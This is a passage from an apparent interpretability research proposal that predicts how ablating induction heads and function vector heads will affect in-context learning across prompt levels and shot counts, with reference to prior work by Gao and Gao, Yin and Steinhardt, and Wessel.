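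One-shot prompts need separate treatment because, at levels two, three and five, a single example shows only one of the two labels, so the model can't learn the other from the prompt. Two-shot prompts show each label once, and four-shot prompts show each label twice. A change in results between two and four shots could therefore come from the gate that Gao and Gao describe. Testing four shots with four different labels would separate the gate's effect from the effect of adding examples.

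The evidence so far suggests that toy-task circuits will partly work on realistic prompts. The ratio should be high at level three, because on SUBJ with "Foo" and "Bar" as labels, removing induction heads hurt Llama-3-8B far more than removing random heads. It should be lower at level five, because the circuits Gao and Gao found with arbitrary labels kept less than half of the example-following margin when the labels were natural words. If Yin and Steinhardt are right, removing induction heads at level four should have little effect as long as the top function vector heads are left intact.

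Predictions about the number of shots are less certain. The toy heads' stress should rise between two and ten shots, as in Wessel's experiments, and may level off by fifty if heads in long prompts divide a fixed amount of attention among more labels. A ratio that stays high at fifty shots on level five would be the strongest evidence yet that letter patterns show how a model uses real examples. A ratio near zero at level three would be harder to explain, because level three keeps the labels from the letter patterns and changes only the text before them.
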